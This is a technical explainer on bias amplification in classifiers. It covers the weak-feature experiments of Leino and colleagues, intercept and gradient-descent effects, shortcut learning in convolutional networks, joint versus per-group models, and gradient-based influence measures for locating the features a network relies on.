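Leino and colleagues are mainly interested in skew that a better classifier would not have. They attribute it to feature asymmetry, where more features point towards one class than towards the other. In their example, a model predicts gender from photographs of faces. Long hair, eyeliner, purses, smiles and necklaces might each be slightly more common among women, while only neckties and moustaches point towards men. If the model gives too much weight to all the slight clues, their random variation will lead it to label some men as women. Fewer clues point towards men, so the errors don't cancel.

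To test this, they generated balanced data, with p = 0.5:

| Feature | Mean in class 0 | Mean in class 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strong feature | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second strong feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every weak feature | 0 | 1 | σ_w, above 1 |

The two strong features point in opposite directions, and all the weak ones point towards class 1. Leino and colleagues trained logistic regressions on this data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and averaged the results over 100 training runs.

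In one experiment, Leino and colleagues fixed σ_w at 10 and varied the number of weak features from 0 to 400. The model over-predicted class 1 more as weak features were added. This skew was strongest with 100 training examples and weaker with 500 and 1,000. In a second experiment, they used 256 weak features and varied σ_w from 1 to 9. Over-prediction appeared only once the variance was high enough, and larger training sets required a higher variance. When the variance became very high, the model reduced the contribution of these features and the skew eased. They conclude that asymmetry alone is not enough to produce the skew and that the features pointing one way must also be weak.

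The learned weights on weak features were larger than optimal, especially with few examples and high variance, and approached the optimum as the training set grew to 1,000 examples.

This last comparison is harder to interpret than it looks because it does not show how large the weights on weak features are relative to the other weights and the intercept. Only their relative size matters, since multiplying all the weights and the intercept of a linear classifier by ten changes none of its decisions.

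Weights also grow for reasons unrelated to asymmetry. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on an unpenalised logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit when a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in this situation as mostly growth in the weights' scale, with a slow change in their direction.

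Fitting the model exactly does not keep its weights from being overestimated either. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) shows that the maximum-likelihood weights, which fit the training data best, can be much too large when there are many features relative to examples. *SLOE* (2021) finds the same in simulated data with 4,000 examples and 800 features.

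### Weak features can be strong together

One of the synthetic datasets had 1,000 weak features with a variance of 3, two strong features, and only 100 examples. On its own, a weak feature allows 61% accuracy at best, and a strong one 69%. But D² adds up over features:

D² = 1 + 1 + 1,000 × (1/3) = 335, so D ≈ 18

With p = 0.5, the error rate of the best classifier is Φ(−D/2), or Φ(−9), which is practically zero. Together, the weak features almost completely determine the class. The strong features alone would give at most 76% accuracy.

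The model that Leino and colleagues trained was 74.9% accurate and had a B of 24.1 points, so false positives made up 24.6% of all cases and false negatives 0.5%. The model recognised nearly every member of class 1 but mislabelled about half of class 0. Since the features contain almost perfect information about the class, these errors come from how the model was fitted. Deleting the weak features would also remove most of the information the model needs to improve.

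### The part of the intercept

The excessive weight on weak features can't by itself explain the skew in these experiments. For any set of weights, the scores in the two classes are normal with the same variance, so an intercept that places zero halfway between the class averages makes both kinds of error equally common. With balanced classes, B is then zero. A systematic B therefore requires an intercept that places zero away from that midpoint.

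For the dataset with 1,000 weak features, the optimal weights are 1/3 on each weak feature and +1 and −1 on the strong ones. The optimal intercept is about −167 because the weak features average 0.5 across the two classes and together add about 167 to the average score.

If the weights were optimal but the intercept stayed at zero, cases from class 1 would score 334 on average, and the model would classify them all correctly. Cases from class 0 would score −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 18, so 48% of them would be misclassified. This gives a B of 24 points and an accuracy of 76%, close to the measured 24.1 points and 74.9%. An intercept stuck at zero would therefore account for both measurements, but this is an inference, because Leino and colleagues do not report their models' intercepts.

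The first step of gradient descent shows how such a mismatch can arise. The weights and intercept start at zero, so the model gives every example a probability of 0.5. Examples from class 1 raise the weight of each weak feature, because the feature averages 1 in that class, while examples from class 0 have no effect on average, because it averages 0 there. The average correction is therefore the same for weak and strong features, although the weak ones should have only a third as much weight. This supports Leino and colleagues' statement that gradient descent "overuses" weak features before it converges. The intercept stays at zero, because each example from class 1 raises it by the same amount as each example from class 0 lowers it. To match the new weights, it should have fallen by about 500 times the change in a single weight.

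Later steps lower the intercept, because the model now gets many class 0 examples wrong. But with 1,002 features and at most 100 training examples, the model can also correct these errors by memorising each example's random feature values. Once it classifies the training examples correctly and confidently, the corrections become tiny and the intercept almost stops moving. Memorised noise doesn't help with new cases, and the model still misclassifies about half of those from class 0. A larger training set is harder to memorise, which fits the finding that the skew fades with more data. Likewise, a higher variance provides more noise to memorise.

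### Is gradient descent to blame?

In an appendix, Leino and colleagues compared training methods on data of the same design. Logistic regression trained with SGD consistently over-predicted class 1, and the skew grew as they added weak features. They found the same skew when they used SGD to train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier designed to maximize the margin between the classes. Three other loss functions gave closely matching results.

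Changing the optimiser made more difference. Logistic regression trained with L-BFGS, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps, showed a smaller skew than with SGD, and in fewer settings. An SVM trained by sequential minimal optimization (SMO), a method designed for SVMs, showed little skew. Leino and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from SGD and not from the logistic loss in particular.

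The comparison rules out the loss function as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent itself, since L-BFGS also uses gradients. The methods also differ in other ways, including how they fit the intercept and how close they come to the solution.

Soudry and colleagues' analysis shows why the intercept could matter so much. An intercept is commonly included by adding a feature that always equals 1. On separable data, gradient descent then moves towards the classifier with the smallest ‖w‖² + b² that keeps every training example at a fixed margin, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and b is the intercept. An ordinary SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone, so it does not penalise a large intercept. With 1,000 weak features of variance 3 and 50 training examples per class, a rough calculation for the classifier that includes b² gives a B of about 22 points. Training for longer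 would therefore not solve the problem. Convergence is also very slow, because the distance to the final direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

An SVM with a freely fitted intercept behaves differently. Nakayama, Yata and Aoshima (2017), in *Support vector machine and its bias correction in high-dimension, low-sample-size settings*, simulated two classes with between 32 and 2,048 features. Every feature had a mean of 0 in one class and 1/3 in the other, the most extreme asymmetry possible. When the 20 training examples were split evenly between the classes and the variances were equal, the SVM performed well as the number of features grew, and their theory predicts no skew. Asymmetry and scarce data together are therefore not enough to cause over-prediction.

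The SVM did become skewed when the classes differed in other ways. With 6 examples of one class and 14 of the other, it made many more errors on the smaller class. With ten of each but variances of 0.6 and 1.4, it made more errors on the class with the larger variance. Nakayama and colleagues derive the size of the shift. On a scale where the two classes should score −1 and +1, the scores move by approximately

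(V₁/n₁ − V₂/n₂)/Δ

Here V is the total variance of the features in a class, n is its number of training examples, and Δ is the squared distance between the class means. With 6 examples in one class and 14 in the other, the shift is 0.86, so the smaller class scores −0.14 on average, almost on the boundary. Subtracting an estimate of the shift from every score largely corrected the problem without removing any features. *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026) also corrects an SVM by shifting its intercept.

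The data design of Leino and colleagues has a symmetry that points to the same cause. Reflecting every case through the midpoint between the class means swaps the two classes and leaves the distribution otherwise unchanged. A training method whose predictions do not depend on where the features have their zero point therefore cannot favour either class on average. SGD's predictions on the raw data do depend on it, because the weak features are centred on zero only in class 0. Subtracting each feature's overall mean first makes the correct intercept zero, which is where SGD usually starts.

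Leino and colleagues used SGDClassifier from scikit-learn, a Python library. The documentation for a release from that period, *sklearn.linear_model.SGDClassifier*, recommends standardising the data to zero mean and unit variance. That release made only five passes over the training data by default. scikit-learn's current guide, *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, estimates that SGD needs to process about a million examples to converge, which would mean 10,000 passes over a dataset of 100. Leino and colleagues don't report their number of passes or whether they standardised the features, so they may not have used the default settings. The guide also calls SGD "merely an optimization technique", so other solvers can fit the same model.

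The experiments show that SGD can produce a large, avoidable skew on data with many weak features that point toward the same class, but they do not show that gradient descent must do so or that the weak features are harmful.

### A test for avoidable amplification

The first test is to fit the model better by standardising the features with the training set's means and standard deviations, then refitting with a solver that does not penalise the intercept, such as L-BFGS with suitable settings. The solver runs until the loss stops improving, and the test is repeated on several splits of the data. If B falls and accuracy on new data rises, the original skew was avoidable. Running SGD for longer on the raw features is a weaker test because the problem with the intercept can persist.

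In an unpenalised logistic regression that has converged, the average predicted probability equals the share of class 1 in the training data, so comparing the two is a useful check on convergence. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* calls this equality the balance property. It holds because the gradient for the intercept is the sum of the differences between predicted probabilities and labels, and this sum must be zero at the best fit. If a model fails the check, it has not converged or a penalty is affecting its intercept. Passing means little when there are more features than examples, because a model that has memorised its training set also passes. The same comparison on held-out data is more informative.

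A second test is to train on a quarter, half and all of the examples, using several random subsets of each size. A B that keeps shrinking as data is added suggests a problem with the fit, while one that levels off together with accuracy is more likely to be unavoidable. The test is less reliable for neural networks, where Hall and colleagues found that more training data does not always lower amplification. Reducing group-level amplification may require longer training as well as more data. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on the extra training required when a model has mostly learned the traits of the majority.

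The third test is to shift only the intercept, leaving the weights unchanged, to the value that brings B to zero on held-out data, and then compare the accuracy of the two versions on a separate test set. For the synthetic data with 1,000 weak features, moving the intercept from zero to −167 would raise accuracy from 76% to almost 100%. In the earlier example with p = 0.75 and D = 1, removing the skew lowers accuracy from 77.7% to 75.4%. The size of B before the shift would not have shown whether accuracy would rise or fall.

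Small test sets can hide the difference. In the example with D = 1, the shift changes the predictions for about 140 of 1,000 test cases. It makes 82 of them wrong and 58 right, a net loss of 24 correct predictions with a standard error of about 12. A test set of 1,000 is therefore barely large enough to detect this 2.4-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

Proposition 1 can give a rough estimate of the unavoidable part, but D should not be estimated from the training data. Nakayama and colleagues show that the squared distance between two sample means is too large on average, by V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂. With 1,000 useless features of variance 1 and 50 examples per class, this excess is 40. The estimated D would be about 6 when the true value is zero, and an auditor would conclude that almost all of the skew was avoidable. A safer method is to divide the gap between the class averages of the model's held-out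 scores by the within-class standard deviation. This gives a D for the model's actual weights, and it also works when the features are correlated, provided the scores are roughly normal with similar variances.

Many real classifiers will have both kinds of skew. Suppose a model has a B of 12 points, and the most accurate intercept reduces it to 5. This change removes 7 points without reducing accuracy. Moving the intercept further to reduce the remaining 5 points would lower accuracy, although better weights or more informative features might still reduce those points.

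## Diagnosing amplification in convolutional networks

No formula gives the least amplification a convolutional network could reach on real images. Researchers instead build datasets in which they control the link between group and class, train many networks on them, and record what raises or lowers amplification. Hall and colleagues did this for group-level amplification in 2022. Their networks are old, but the experiments are still informative because they vary one factor at a time.

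### Groups made by inverting pictures

Hall and colleagues used two datasets, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories). They randomly assigned half of the categories to the positive class and half to the negative class. To create groups, they inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows and is easy to detect. A network trained to detect it was right for 100% of the Fashion MNIST pictures and 96% of those in CIFAR-100.

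A number ε between 0 and ½ sets the strength of the link between inversion and label. Positive pictures are inverted with probability ½ − ε, and negative ones with probability ½ + ε. With ε = 0.3, 80% of normal pictures are positive, compared with 20% of inverted ones, a gap of 2ε, or 60 percentage points.

The experiments used ResNets with 18 layers for Fashion MNIST and 110 for CIFAR-100. ResNets are convolutional networks that add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The amplification score was the attribute-to-task measure, averaged over 20 runs per setting (50 in the experiments on training time).

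Because the classes and the groups are equally large, this score has a simple form. Call a picture "matching" if it belongs to the usual class for its group, and "conflicting" if it does not. Then

score = (errors on conflicting pictures − errors on matching pictures) / all pictures

With ε = 0.3, 20% of the pictures are conflicting. A network that classified by inversion alone would get all of these wrong and the rest right, for an accuracy of 80% and a score of 0.20. A network that did not use inversion and misclassified a random 10% of pictures would score 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06, so ordinary mistakes look like a reduction in bias. They can also hide a network's reliance on inversion, since a network that misclassifies 10% of matching pictures and 40% of conflicting ones scores zero.

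### What raises and lowers amplification

The networks amplified the bias at intermediate values of ε. Amplification generally increased with ε until ε came close to ½, where the score has to fall because it can't exceed the share of conflicting pictures, ½ − ε. At ε = ½ no conflicting pictures remain, so every error lowers the score. It was zero there on Fashion MNIST and negative on CIFAR-100, where inversion is harder to recognise. The score was also zero at ε = 0, but this is not very informative because the measure cannot detect a link that a model creates by itself.

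Hall and colleagues then varied the capacity of the CIFAR-100 network, meaning how complex a function it can learn. They tried depths from 8 to 110 layers, widths from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer, and weight decay from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, so more of it means less capacity. In all three experiments, amplification was lowest at a medium capacity and rose on either side.

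They suggest a different cause for each side of the V. A small network cannot extract complicated patterns, so it relies on inversion instead. A large network can recognise both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to make its predictions more confident, which lowers the training loss. These explanations are plausible, but the V shape alone doesn't confirm them.

The most accurate network did not amplify bias the least. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width. Accuracy peaked at a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, but amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, so tuning only for accuracy would give too little weight decay to minimise amplification.

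*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that linear regression with a penalty on large weights has a similar conflict, but in the opposite direction. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Raising the penalty slightly above the value that minimises test error makes the model rely more on such a feature. A developer therefore has to try both stronger and weaker penalties.

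Amplification was highest at an intermediate training-set size, although accuracy rose steadily with more data. Hall's team trained on 10% to 100% of the CIFAR-100 pictures and used more passes for the smaller sets, so that every network received the same number of updates. They attribute the low amplification on very small sets to overfitting, because a network that memorises accidental patterns may never learn the link with inversion. The score would also fall because such a network makes more errors on matching pictures. Either way, low amplification on a small dataset does not indicate a good model.

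They also tested whether overconfident networks amplify bias more, using the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Amplification rose with calibration error among large networks but fell as calibration error rose among small ones. As the training set shrank, calibration error kept rising while amplification first rose and then fell. Calibration error is therefore a poor substitute for measuring amplification directly.

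### Easy groups and hard classes

Hall and colleagues saw the clearest pattern when they followed 50 networks through training at ε = 0.3. Amplification was by far strongest in the early passes through the training data and declined as accuracy improved. It rose slightly after each reduction in step size, including near the end. Accuracy on matching pictures rose sharply almost at once, while accuracy on conflicting pictures started very low and climbed slowly. The networks apparently learned to recognise inversion first and the objects later.

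To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the roles of object and inversion. The networks now classified pictures as inverted or not, and the kind of object determined the group. If training in general caused amplification, it should have appeared early again. Instead, the networks weakened the bias at first, and this effect mostly disappeared later as they began to use the object as well.

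A further experiment changed the difficulty gradually. Each example was a blend of two CIFAR-10 photographs, such as an airplane that determined the class and a bird that determined the group:

picture = η × group photograph + (1 − η) × class photograph

At low η, where the group was hard to see, the networks weakened the bias. The score began to rise once η passed 0.5 and became positive at higher values of η. This happened at all three values of ε tested.

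Together, the experiments show that amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class. Some amplification may be unavoidable. At η = 1, only the group photograph is visible, so even the Bayes-optimal classifier must predict the class from the group. With a 60-point gap in the data, it would be right 80% of the time and widen the gap to 100 points. Clearer pictures of the class would help, but removing the group features would reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance.

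Inversion is an extreme case because it changes the whole picture and is nearly impossible to miss. Gender or age in a photograph can be much harder to recognise. The experiments also covered only two classes and two groups at a time.

### A proof that the shortcut comes first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) explains why an easy feature can crowd out a harder one, with a proof for a small network and an artificial task. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called XOR. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise.

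The network has two layers, and its units output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Training adjusts both layers at once, starts from small weights and draws a large batch of new examples at every step. The proof also requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. Under these conditions, the network trains on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, yet its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it fails.

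Early in training, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR grow by similar factors per step, but the shortcut receives an additional push that is larger by a factor of about √d. Soon the network classifies by the shortcut alone. It then predicts the examples that fit the shortcut correctly and confidently, so they produce almost no correction and XOR learning stalls. The examples that contradict the shortcut still produce large corrections, but there are too few of them to keep XOR learning going.

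The outcome can be different if λ stays fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealised version with a single unit, in which the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence matches the shortcut's reliability, 1 − λ. XOR then grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 when the shortcut fails in 10% of cases and 0.09 when it fails in 1%, so learning is more than four times slower in the second case. In simulations of full networks with 100 inputs, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps when λ was large enough. The shortcut remained, but in different units from XOR. This separation would make it easier to delete the shortcut without harming the rest, although real networks have more layers and many competing features.

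Bachoc and colleagues measured a similar delay in ordinary image networks. They removed 99% of the pictures from one CIFAR-10 class and kept the other nine classes intact. An 18-layer ResNet misclassified almost all of the small class for about 60 passes through the data. After reaching 90% accuracy overall, it needed 292% more training to reach 90% on the small class. The smallest network needed 450% more training and the largest needed 145% more. On US census data, where the minority was high-income women (3% of the training set), the extra training was 416%. These accuracies were measured on the training data, so they show when a network fits the minority but not how well it handles new cases.

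According to the theory, the delay is easy to overlook because, when the minority is small, a solution that fits only the majority lies very close to one that fits both groups, and the gradients between them are tiny. In one experiment with a 3% minority, the two sets of weights differed by only 0.6% of their overall size, but training took 469 passes to get from the first to the second.

Bias can also change direction during training. *Bias in Motion* (2024) derives cases in which the favoured group changes more than once, so measuring bias only at the start and end of training would not reveal every change.

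### Joint and separate models

So far, group and class were linked in the data, or one part of the data was much smaller. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, ask what happens when the groups are equally large and have no link to the class. They compare two gaps in accuracy. One is the gap between the groups when a single joint model serves both. The other is the gap when each group has its own model, trained only on that group. The ratio of the joint gap to the separate gap shows how much joint training adds:

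amplification ratio = joint gap / separate gap

Suppose the joint model misclassifies 10% of one group and 4% of the other, while the separate models misclassify 9% and 5%. The gaps are then 6 and 4 percentage points, a ratio of 1.5.

One experiment used easy and hard groups built from CIFAR-100. In one combination, the easy group required the network to distinguish flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard group required it to distinguish medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Across 30 such combinations, an 18-layer ResNet had a ratio of 1.19 ± 0.12. LeNet, a much simpler network, had a ratio of 0.84 ± 0.04, but simple networks were also inaccurate overall, so they may just have performed badly on both groups.

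The same happened with photographs of faces. Bell and Sagun trained networks to estimate age on FairFace, a dataset labelled with perceived race, after equalising the size and age distribution of the groups. Joint training widened the gap between faces labelled Black and all but one of the other groups, while gaps measured against faces labelled white shrank. The network still favoured some groups despite the balanced data.

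Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, give a theory of this ratio, with squared prediction errors in place of accuracy. They study ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to a numerical label and penalises large weights. To imitate networks of different sizes, they replace the features with m random combinations of them and then fit weights to those. The result is a two-layer network with a random first layer and no nonlinear units. The theory allows groups to differ in size, in the spread of their features, in the noise in their labels and in the true relation between features and label.

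The theory predicts that a joint model can amplify the gap even when the groups are the same size and there are no spurious features. The amount of amplification depends on the number of features and the size of the model, both relative to the number of training examples, n.

When there are more features than examples, the joint gap peaks at m = n, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every example, noise included. Each separate model is trained on only half of the data, so the separate gap peaks at m = n/2. The ratio therefore falls below 1 at m = n/2 and peaks above 1 at m = n. For much larger models, it levels off above 1. Large models amplify most when the number of features is close to the number of examples.

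Amplification also depends on the penalty. With a strong penalty, the joint and separate gaps are about equal. As the penalty weakens, amplification grows and then levels off in models with more parameters than examples, while smaller models reduce the gap. Near m = n, the ratio first falls below 1 and then rises above it, so an intermediate penalty may work best. Subramonian and colleagues treat short training as equivalent to a strong penalty, which is an approximation. If it holds, stopping early should limit amplification in a large model.

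Simulations with 400 examples agreed closely with the theory. The researchers also trained a convolutional network to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, after colouring each digit red or green at random to mark its group. They flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. The separate models had a much larger gap than the joint model, as the theory predicts, because the joint model could use what it learned from the cleaner red labels to classify green digits. The experiment confirmed a predicted reduction of the gap but did not test whether the theory predicts amplification in images. When the researchers varied the size of the last hidden layer instead, the joint model's gap fell as expected, but the separate models' gap did not.

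The ratio compares one way of training with another, whereas B and the attribute-to-task score compare predictions with true labels. The ratio can exceed 1 even when neither of the other two measures shows amplification, for instance if each group's errors are half false positives and half false negatives. The attribute-to-task score could not measure amplification in the digit experiment because colour had no link to the class.

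A ratio is also unstable when its denominator is small. In one simplified case with balanced groups, Subramonian and colleagues derive a ratio of c/|c − 1|, where c is the label noise in the harder group divided by that in the easier one. The ratio is 2 when c = 2 and 11 when c = 1.1. The joint gap is smaller in the second case, but the ratio is larger because the separate gap is almost zero. An auditor should therefore report both gaps as well as the ratio.

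The studies disagree about what a developer should change:

| Change | Hall and colleagues: attribute-to-task score | Bell and Sagun: ratio in ResNets | Subramonian and colleagues: ratio in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Falls, then rises | Falls towards 1 with width | Depends on the number of features; can stay above 1 |
| Stronger penalty on weights | Falls, then rises | Almost no effect | Moves towards 1 |
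| Longer training | Falls from an early peak, with a slight rise at the end | Peaks early, then settles just above 1 | Rises in large models, falls in small ones |

Differences in measures and data explain some of the disagreement. Bell and Sagun cite earlier work in which larger models relied more on spurious features when groups were unbalanced, but less as the groups became balanced. The conflict over training time is harder to explain, since both columns on the right concern the same ratio. The measurements on real networks deserve more weight here, because the theory leaves out nonlinear units and does not follow training step by step. No setting reduces amplification in every case, so developers have to test their own model.

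### Checks before deleting a feature

Several of the causes above can be fixed without removing any features. The checks below test for these causes, starting with the checks that take the least effort. All of them require runs with several random seeds and group labels for at least some of the data.

1. Compute the error rate for each combination of class and group on held-out data. Much higher error rates on conflicting cases suggest that the network relies on the group or on something that goes with it, even if the amplification score is zero. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise uses conflicting samples to define when one feature is a shortcut relative to another.

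2. Plot those error rates over the whole of training, including the periods after each change in step size. If accuracy on conflicting cases is still rising at the end, train for longer. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop, because it can look good long before the network has learned the rare cases.

3. Compare how hard the group and the class are to recognise. One way is to train the same kind of network to predict each of them, using a sample in which they are unrelated. If the class is easier, look for another cause first, such as a badly set threshold. Some developers will not want to build a model that predicts a sensitive attribute. The curves from the second check then offer indirect evidence: a fast rise on matching cases and a slow one on conflicting cases suggest that the group is easier.

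4. Vary weight decay, width and depth in both directions, choose a setting by accuracy and amplification together, and confirm it on fresh data.

5. Train on smaller subsets, as for a linear model, to see whether more data would help. Give each subset proportionally more passes, as Hall's team did.

6. Train a separate model for each group, with equally large training sets, and compare the joint and separate gaps. A gap of the same size in both cases suggests that one group's pictures are harder or its labels noisier, which deleting features from the joint model won't fix. If joint training widens the gap, give the disadvantaged group more weight. On FairFace, Bell and Sagun reduced the gaps by adding about 60% more faces labelled Black, and to a lesser extent by drawing the existing ones twice as often.

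If, after these changes, the network still misclassifies conflicting cases much more often than other cases, the next step is to find out which features it relies on in those errors.

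## Computing the influence of each feature

Researchers can find out which features a network relies on by changing each one slightly and seeing how the output responds. Leino and colleagues turned this idea into a general measure in 2018.

### An average gradient

The measure requires three choices: a layer, an output quantity and a set of inputs. The layer divides the network into a lower part, which turns an input into a list of activations z, and an upper part g, which turns those activations into the output quantity. The influence of unit j is

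influence(j) = average of ∂g/∂zⱼ over the chosen inputs

The gradient ∂g/∂zⱼ is the rate at which the quantity changes when activation j changes slightly and the other activations in the layer stay fixed.

Each choice changes the question. The table shows this for a network that recognises vehicles.

| Output quantity | Inputs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Output for "sports car" | One picture | What makes the network label this picture a sports car? |
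| Output for "sports car" | All pictures of sports cars | What does it generally use to recognise sports cars? |
| Output for "sports car" minus output for "convertible" | All pictures of sports cars | What does it use to tell sports cars from convertibles? |

The choice of layer determines which features can be identified as influential. At a middle layer of VGG16, the units with the most influence on the label "sports car" for one picture responded to the car's wheel and side. When the output for "convertible" was subtracted from the output for "sports car", the most influential unit responded to the hard top.

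To investigate errors on conflicting pictures, one would compute influence on those pictures. Averaging over a mixed set can hide a unit's effect. If its gradient is +2 on half of the pictures and −2 on the rest, its influence is zero, even though the unit affects every prediction.

Leino and colleagues justify the measure with axioms. For input features, they require that:

- in a linear model, a feature's influence equals its weight
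- a feature has the same influence in two models if their gradients for it agree on all the inputs that can occur in the chosen set
- the influence over a mixture of sets is the weighted average of the influences over each set

Only the average gradient satisfies all three axioms. At any single input, some linear model has the same gradient as the network, so the feature's influence there must equal its weight in that model. Averaging extends the result to any set of inputs. Two more axioms cover internal units. A unit's influence must not depend on how one divides up the rest of the network, and a unit that exactly reproduces an input must have the same influence as that input.

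The proofs show that the measure follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms suit a particular purpose. The second axiom has a clear advantage because it excludes the network's behavior on inputs that never occur. The first axiom is more problematic because it relies on a feature's weight, which depends on the feature's unit of measurement.

In practice, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose the layer, the output quantity and a set of held-out inputs.
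2. Run each input through the network and record the activations at the chosen layer.
3. Compute the gradient of the quantity with respect to those activations. One backward pass per input covers all units.
4. Average each unit's gradients over the inputs, keeping their signs.
5. Sort the units from the most positive influence to the most negative.
6. Set the units at the top of the list to zero, one after another, and check that the quantity falls.

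Leino and colleagues carried out this last check on VGG16 with five classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The output for the correct class dropped steeply as they switched off units. A single ranking for the whole class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each picture. When they removed pixels instead, a single ranking did noticeably worse, as expected when the same object appears in different places.

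### At the last layer, influence is weight

The removal method of Leino and colleagues applies this measure to the activations that enter the last layer. In a binary classifier, that layer is a logistic regression. If p is its probability and wⱼ is the weight of unit j, the gradient is

∂p/∂zⱼ = p(1 − p) × wⱼ

and averaging over the inputs gives

influence(j) = wⱼ × average of p(1 − p)

The average of p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every unit. Ranking units by influence therefore gives the same order as ranking them by signed weight, which requires no data. Conflicting and matching pictures produce the same order, so at this layer changing the inputs cannot help identify which units cause the errors on conflicting pictures.

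If the network has a separate output for each of the two classes, wⱼ is the difference between the unit's two weights. With more than two classes, the common factor disappears. The gradient of the probability of class c is then

p_c × (w_cj − Σ p_k w_kj), summed over all classes k

The sum depends on which other classes the network considers likely for each input, so different inputs can produce different rankings.

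The measured influence also depends on whether the gradient is taken of the probability or the score. The probability's gradient is the score's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. At earlier layers, where gradients vary between inputs, averaging the probability's gradients therefore gives little weight to the network's most confident predictions, including its confident mistakes. Using the score avoids this.

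### The effect of scale

Suppose a spam filter has a weight of 0.8 on the number of links and 0.002 on the length of the email in characters. Links appear to have 400 times as much influence as length. If the same filter measures length in thousands of characters, its predictions stay the same, but the weight on length becomes 2 and length appears more influential than links.

Multiplying each weight by the feature's standard deviation solves this problem. If the standard deviation is one link for the number of links and 1,000 characters for length, the results are 0.8 and 2 in either version.

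A weak feature can look strong because its weight depends on the units it is recorded in. In the synthetic data of Leino and colleagues, the optimal weight is 1 for a strong feature and 1/3 for a weak feature with a variance of 3. Recording the weak feature in units ten times as large raises its optimal weight to 3.3, although the feature contains no more information about the class. Multiplying each weight by the feature's standard deviation gives 1 for the strong feature and 0.58 for the weak one, whatever the units. A method that identifies weak features by their small influence needs this correction unless all the features have similar scales.

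Units inside a network have no natural scale either. Each unit in VGG16's hidden layers outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its constant by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, leaves the network's predictions unchanged but cuts the unit's influence to a tenth of its previous value.

### Influence and contribution

A unit can have a large influence on the score but add almost nothing to it on average. Suppose one unit has a weight of 2 and an activation of 1, but is active on only 1% of pictures. Another has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 3 on every picture. Their influences are 2 and 0.5, but they add an average of 0.02 and 1.5 to the score. Deleting the second unit therefore changes the score far more on average, although the same change could be made by lowering the intercept by 1.5.

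Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, propose a measure of contribution called conductance. It follows the input along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual picture and adds up the change in output that passes through each unit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the conductances of all units in a layer add up to the total change in output, a property called completeness. At the last layer, the conductance for the score is simply

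wⱼ × (activation on the picture − activation on the baseline)

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise influence for lacking completeness. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, so it need not add up to the output. They also object that a path from a baseline can pass through inputs unlike any real picture. The choice of path is partly a convention, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* finds that different axioms justify different paths. Conductance was slow to compute at first, but *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to use on large networks.

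Contribution is a more relevant measure for someone who plans to delete units, because setting a last-layer unit to zero changes the score by exactly the unit's weight times its activation. This product is the unit's conductance relative to a baseline where the unit is inactive.

An earlier layer is more useful when the last layer's units respond to mixtures of things, or when we want to check whether the network uses different features for different groups of pictures. The formula also works for features that are not single units, such as those found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activations into simpler parts.

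### Experts on ImageNet

Leino and colleagues also tested whether the most influential units are enough to recognise a class. They used VGG16's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units and is followed by two more layers. For each of five randomly chosen classes, they built an "expert" by keeping the units with the most positive and the most negative influence and setting the rest to zero. They tried different numbers of each kind and chose the combination with the best recall, the share of pictures of the class that the network recognises. For comparison, they also built experts from the units with the highest average activation.

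| Class | Recall of original network | Recall of expert chosen by influence | Recall of expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

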